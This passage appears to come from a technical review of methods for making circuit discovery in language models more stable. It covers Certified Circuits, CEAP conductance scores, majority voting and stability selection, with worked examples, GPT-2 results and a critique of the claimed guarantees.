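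The 99.9% accounts only for the randomness of the deletions, which could make 1,000 runs give a misleading estimate of how often the method selects an edge. It doesn't measure how well the prompts represent the task or the probability that the edge belongs to the mechanism.

The theorem is also stronger than its proof supports. It states that a certified edge keeps its label on every dataset within the radius, and Anani and colleagues conclude that the circuit remains unchanged. The proof shows only that the majority cannot flip, which rules out a change from "in" to "out" but not a change to "abstain". For example, an edge might have a selection probability of 0.96 when the threshold is 0.95 and the deletion probability is 0.6. After one prompt changes, the proof guarantees a selection probability of at least 0.56. If it fell that far, the method would abstain and the edge would drop out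 of the certified circuit. An edge labelled "abstain" could also enter the circuit, so the list of edges can change within the radius.

### Results in GPT-2 small

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts per task to find the circuits. They tested the circuits on 100 new prompts of the same kind and on 100 with added distractions, such as an extra clause before the answer. IOI-Hard is a version of IOI with longer prompts. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit's most likely next token is the right answer. The table shows each method's highest accuracy at any circuit size and the proportion of edges needed to reach it.

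| Task and test prompts | Radius | EAP-IG accuracy | Edges | Certified accuracy | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, same kind | 9 | 1.00 | 30% | 1.00 | 12.9% |
| IOI-Hard, same kind | 42 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than, same kind | 50 | 1.00 | 4% | 1.00 | 1.0% |
| IOI, distractions | 8 | 0.99 | 80% | 1.00 | 48.7% |
| IOI-Hard, distractions | 42 | 0.85 | 30% | 0.91 | 29.7% |
| Greater-Than, distractions | 59 | 1.00 | 4% | 1.00 | 0.8% |

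The certified circuits were at least as accurate as the plain EAP-IG circuits and always smaller, though the certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges. The comparison somewhat favours certification. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of threshold and deletion probability for each task and reported the most accurate, whereas plain EAP-IG had no such settings to tune. The plain circuits also have round sizes such as 20% and 30%, so a finer search might have found smaller ones that worked equally well.

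The largest radii raise another problem. With 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99, about 37% of the random samples should contain no prompts at all. EAP-IG cannot score edges without prompts, yet many edges got more than 90% of the votes, so the software must handle empty samples specially. If it redraws them, the radius formula no longer applies. Repeating the derivation for non-empty samples, with a threshold of 0.95, gives a radius of 33 replaced prompts instead of 59.

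A deletion probability this high also changes which edges the procedure selects. Most non-empty samples contain only one or two prompts, so to be selected, an edge must rank among the top edges for nearly every prompt individually. Suppose each sample had a single prompt and an edge mattered in only one of 15 templates. The method would leave that edge out in about 93% of runs. This exceeds the threshold of 0.85 that Anani and colleagues used for IOI-Hard, so the edge would be certified as "out" even if the model could not do the task in that template without it.

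As with the bootstrap filter, there is little direct evidence of stability in language models. Anani and colleagues measured the overlap between rediscovered circuits only in image classifiers. Forty repeats with different random deletions had an average overlap of 0.973, but all used the same images, so this mainly confirms that 1,000 runs are enough. They also compared circuits from different image collections, which is a more useful test, and certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones.

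### Conductance-based scores

A different approach is to improve the scores themselves. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG combines gradients. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in n steps. Let a₀, a₁, …, aₙ be an activation at the successive points and g₀, g₁, …, gₙ₋₁ the gradient of the output with respect to that activation at the start of each step. The two scores are

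EAP-IG = (aₙ − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁)/n

CEAP = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + gₙ₋₁(aₙ − aₙ₋₁)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight. CEAP uses conductance, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. The two scores are equal if the activation moves at a constant rate, but in a real network it may barely move for most steps and then jump.

The paper gives an example in which this matters. Two branches, P and Q, add their outputs together, and the input moves in three steps:

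| Step | Change in P's activation | P's gradient | Change in Q's activation | Q's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

P changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and Q changes it by 1.00. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies P's total movement of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3, which gives 1.11, and gives Q a score of 1.00. It therefore ranks P first, although patching Q would change the output more. P's activation moves most during the second step, when it has no effect on the output, and EAP-IG ignores this. (The paper's own EAP-IG values, 10/3 and 3, are three times too large, but the order is the same.)

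The paper proves that CEAP never makes this mistake when the output is a sum of separate branches. If patching one branch has a larger effect than patching another, the first branch gets the larger absolute score. EAP-IG lacks this property, which the paper calls additive order preservation. The theorem is exact only for sums, which excludes OR gates, where either of two edges is enough, and the later layers of a transformer, which combine their inputs in more complicated ways. The theorem also concerns the order of edges for one pair of prompts, so whether the order will be similar on another sample has to be tested.

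The test used four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 per task. CEAP and EAP-IG were each run on every sample, and overlap was measured as the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits from the same method. The test covered many circuit sizes, with each template kept separate, for subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG circuits, or more.

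This is the most direct evidence that any of these methods improves stability, but it comes from only six pairs of four samples, and the pairs are not independent of each other. Keeping the templates separate also removes a major source of variation, so the result doesn't show that CEAP circuits would agree across templates. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached good faithfulness with fewer edges for nearly all the subject-verb templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. CEAP takes about as long to run as EAP-IG, so there is little reason not to use it.

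### Keeping edges that most runs select

The simplest way to combine repeated runs is to keep the edges that appear in most of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend this after finding that a core of edges shared by most of their conditions performed nearly as well as the complete circuits. Anani and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, circuits chosen by majority vote were more accurate than those from a single run. Certified circuits were more accurate still with the same number of runs as the majority vote, so the higher threshold improved accuracy beyond the benefit of averaging. Anani and colleagues did not repeat this comparison in GPT-2.

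The compute needed for resampling depends on the scoring method. EAP-IG averages scores over prompts, so a researcher can compute each prompt's scores once, store them, and recombine them for every sample. Anani and colleagues used the same method in an image classifier, where 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one. ACDC, by contrast, has to repeat its whole search for each sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their ACDC extractions took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited them to three repeats per condition.

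Voting can also break a circuit that contains interchangeable edges. Suppose a component needs any one of three edges, and each run of ACDC keeps one of them at random. Each edge appears in about a third of the runs, so a majority vote drops all three and cuts off the component. With a threshold of 0.95, two interchangeable edges are enough to cause this. The remaining edges are stable, but the circuit may no longer work, so a researcher has to measure its faithfulness again after the vote.

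### Stability selection

Statisticians studied this kind of voting long before circuit researchers did. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) presents a method for finding the few variables that matter among thousands of candidates, such as the genes that affect how much of a vitamin a bacterium produces. The method draws a random half of the data, runs a selection procedure on it, and repeats this about 100 times. It keeps every variable selected in at least a proportion π of the runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that values of π between 0.6 and 0.9 usually give similar results.

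If each run selects q of the M candidates on average, the expected number of false selections V satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × M)

For GPT-2 small, M is 32,491. If each run selects the top 1% of edges, q is 325, and with π = 0.9 the bound is 325²/(0.8 × 32,491), or about 4 expected false edges. With π = 0.6 it is about 16. With π = 0.9, each run could select at most 161 edges to keep the bound at 1, and at most 36 to keep the family-wise error rate within 5%.

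The bound therefore lets a researcher choose k to meet a target error rate, which top-k selection alone cannot do. Besides independent data, it assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept, and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could swap places without changing the probabilities of selection. Edges are unlikely to be exchangeable. An edge whose effect varies widely between prompts will reach the top 1% by chance more often than one whose effect barely varies, and edges into the same input tend to rise and fall together. A bound of 4 false edges is therefore a rough guide for circuits. Prompts from shared templates also violate independence, so each subsample should contain half of the templates instead of half of the prompts.

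*Variable selection with error control* (2011) proposes a version of stability selection that runs the selection procedure on both halves of each split. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), this version's bounds need neither exchangeability nor the assumption about random guessing. The guarantee is weaker, since it limits the expected number of selected variables that the procedure would rarely choose on half the data, whether or not those variables are truly irrelevant. This guarantee may suit circuits better, because nearly every edge has some small effect and it is hard to define a truly irrelevant one.

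Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their method on data where they knew which variables were irrelevant. They took the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples and shuffled the values of all but six genes, which destroyed any real relationship between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. The lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, selected 14 shuffled genes with the usual tuning. When they ranked genes by how often the lasso selected them, four of the six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled gene. Circuit researchers could run a similar test by randomly flipping the signs of some edges' scores from prompt to prompt, which removes their average effect, and counting how many of those edges are still selected.

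The four ways of using repeated runs differ in what they resample and what they promise:

| Method | Data for each run | Rule for keeping an edge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap filter | Same size, drawn with replacement | Interval around the mean score clears a threshold | None, because the interval is too narrow |
| Majority vote | New or resampled prompts | Selected in most runs | None |
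| Certified Circuits | Each prompt deleted with probability p | Probability of selection above τ | Majority survives r changes to the prompts |
| Stability selection | Random half | Selected in at least a proportion π of runs | Limit on expected false selections, under assumptions |

### How a stable circuit can be wrong

A method that ignored the data and always returned the same 100 edges would have a Jaccard index of 1, and those edges would get every vote in every run. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* acknowledges that such a method could game its stability measure, so it also checks that CEAP circuits are faithful.

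Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Stability measures an estimate's variance, which is how much it changes from sample to sample, but not its bias, which is how far it is from the truth on average. EAP's scores for saturated edges can have low variance but high bias. In the earlier example, patching an edge changed the logit difference by −1.99, but EAP gave it a score of −0.06. Suppose another edge has a true effect and an EAP score that are both −0.20, and both edges' average scores have a standard error of 0.01. EAP will then rank the weaker edge above the stronger one on practically every sample. If the cut-off falls between them, the stronger edge will be missing from practically every circuit, and Certified Circuits would label it "out" with high confidence.

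The certificate would be correct, because it concerns how EAP's results change with the prompts. The edge's causal importance depends on how the model behaves when a researcher patches that edge. Resampling cannot reveal an error that EAP makes on every sample.

Changing the method between runs can help. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated data with an irrelevant variable that the ordinary lasso could not easily separate from two relevant ones. Giving each variable a random penalty in every run improved the separation, because the lasso's tendency to pick the irrelevant variable depended on the exact penalties. Running ACDC in several random orders works similarly. Such changes do not reveal an error common to all the runs, such as EAP's low score for a saturated edge. To find that error, the researcher would have to patch the edge exactly, along with a random sample of the other edges that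 the method consistently leaves out.
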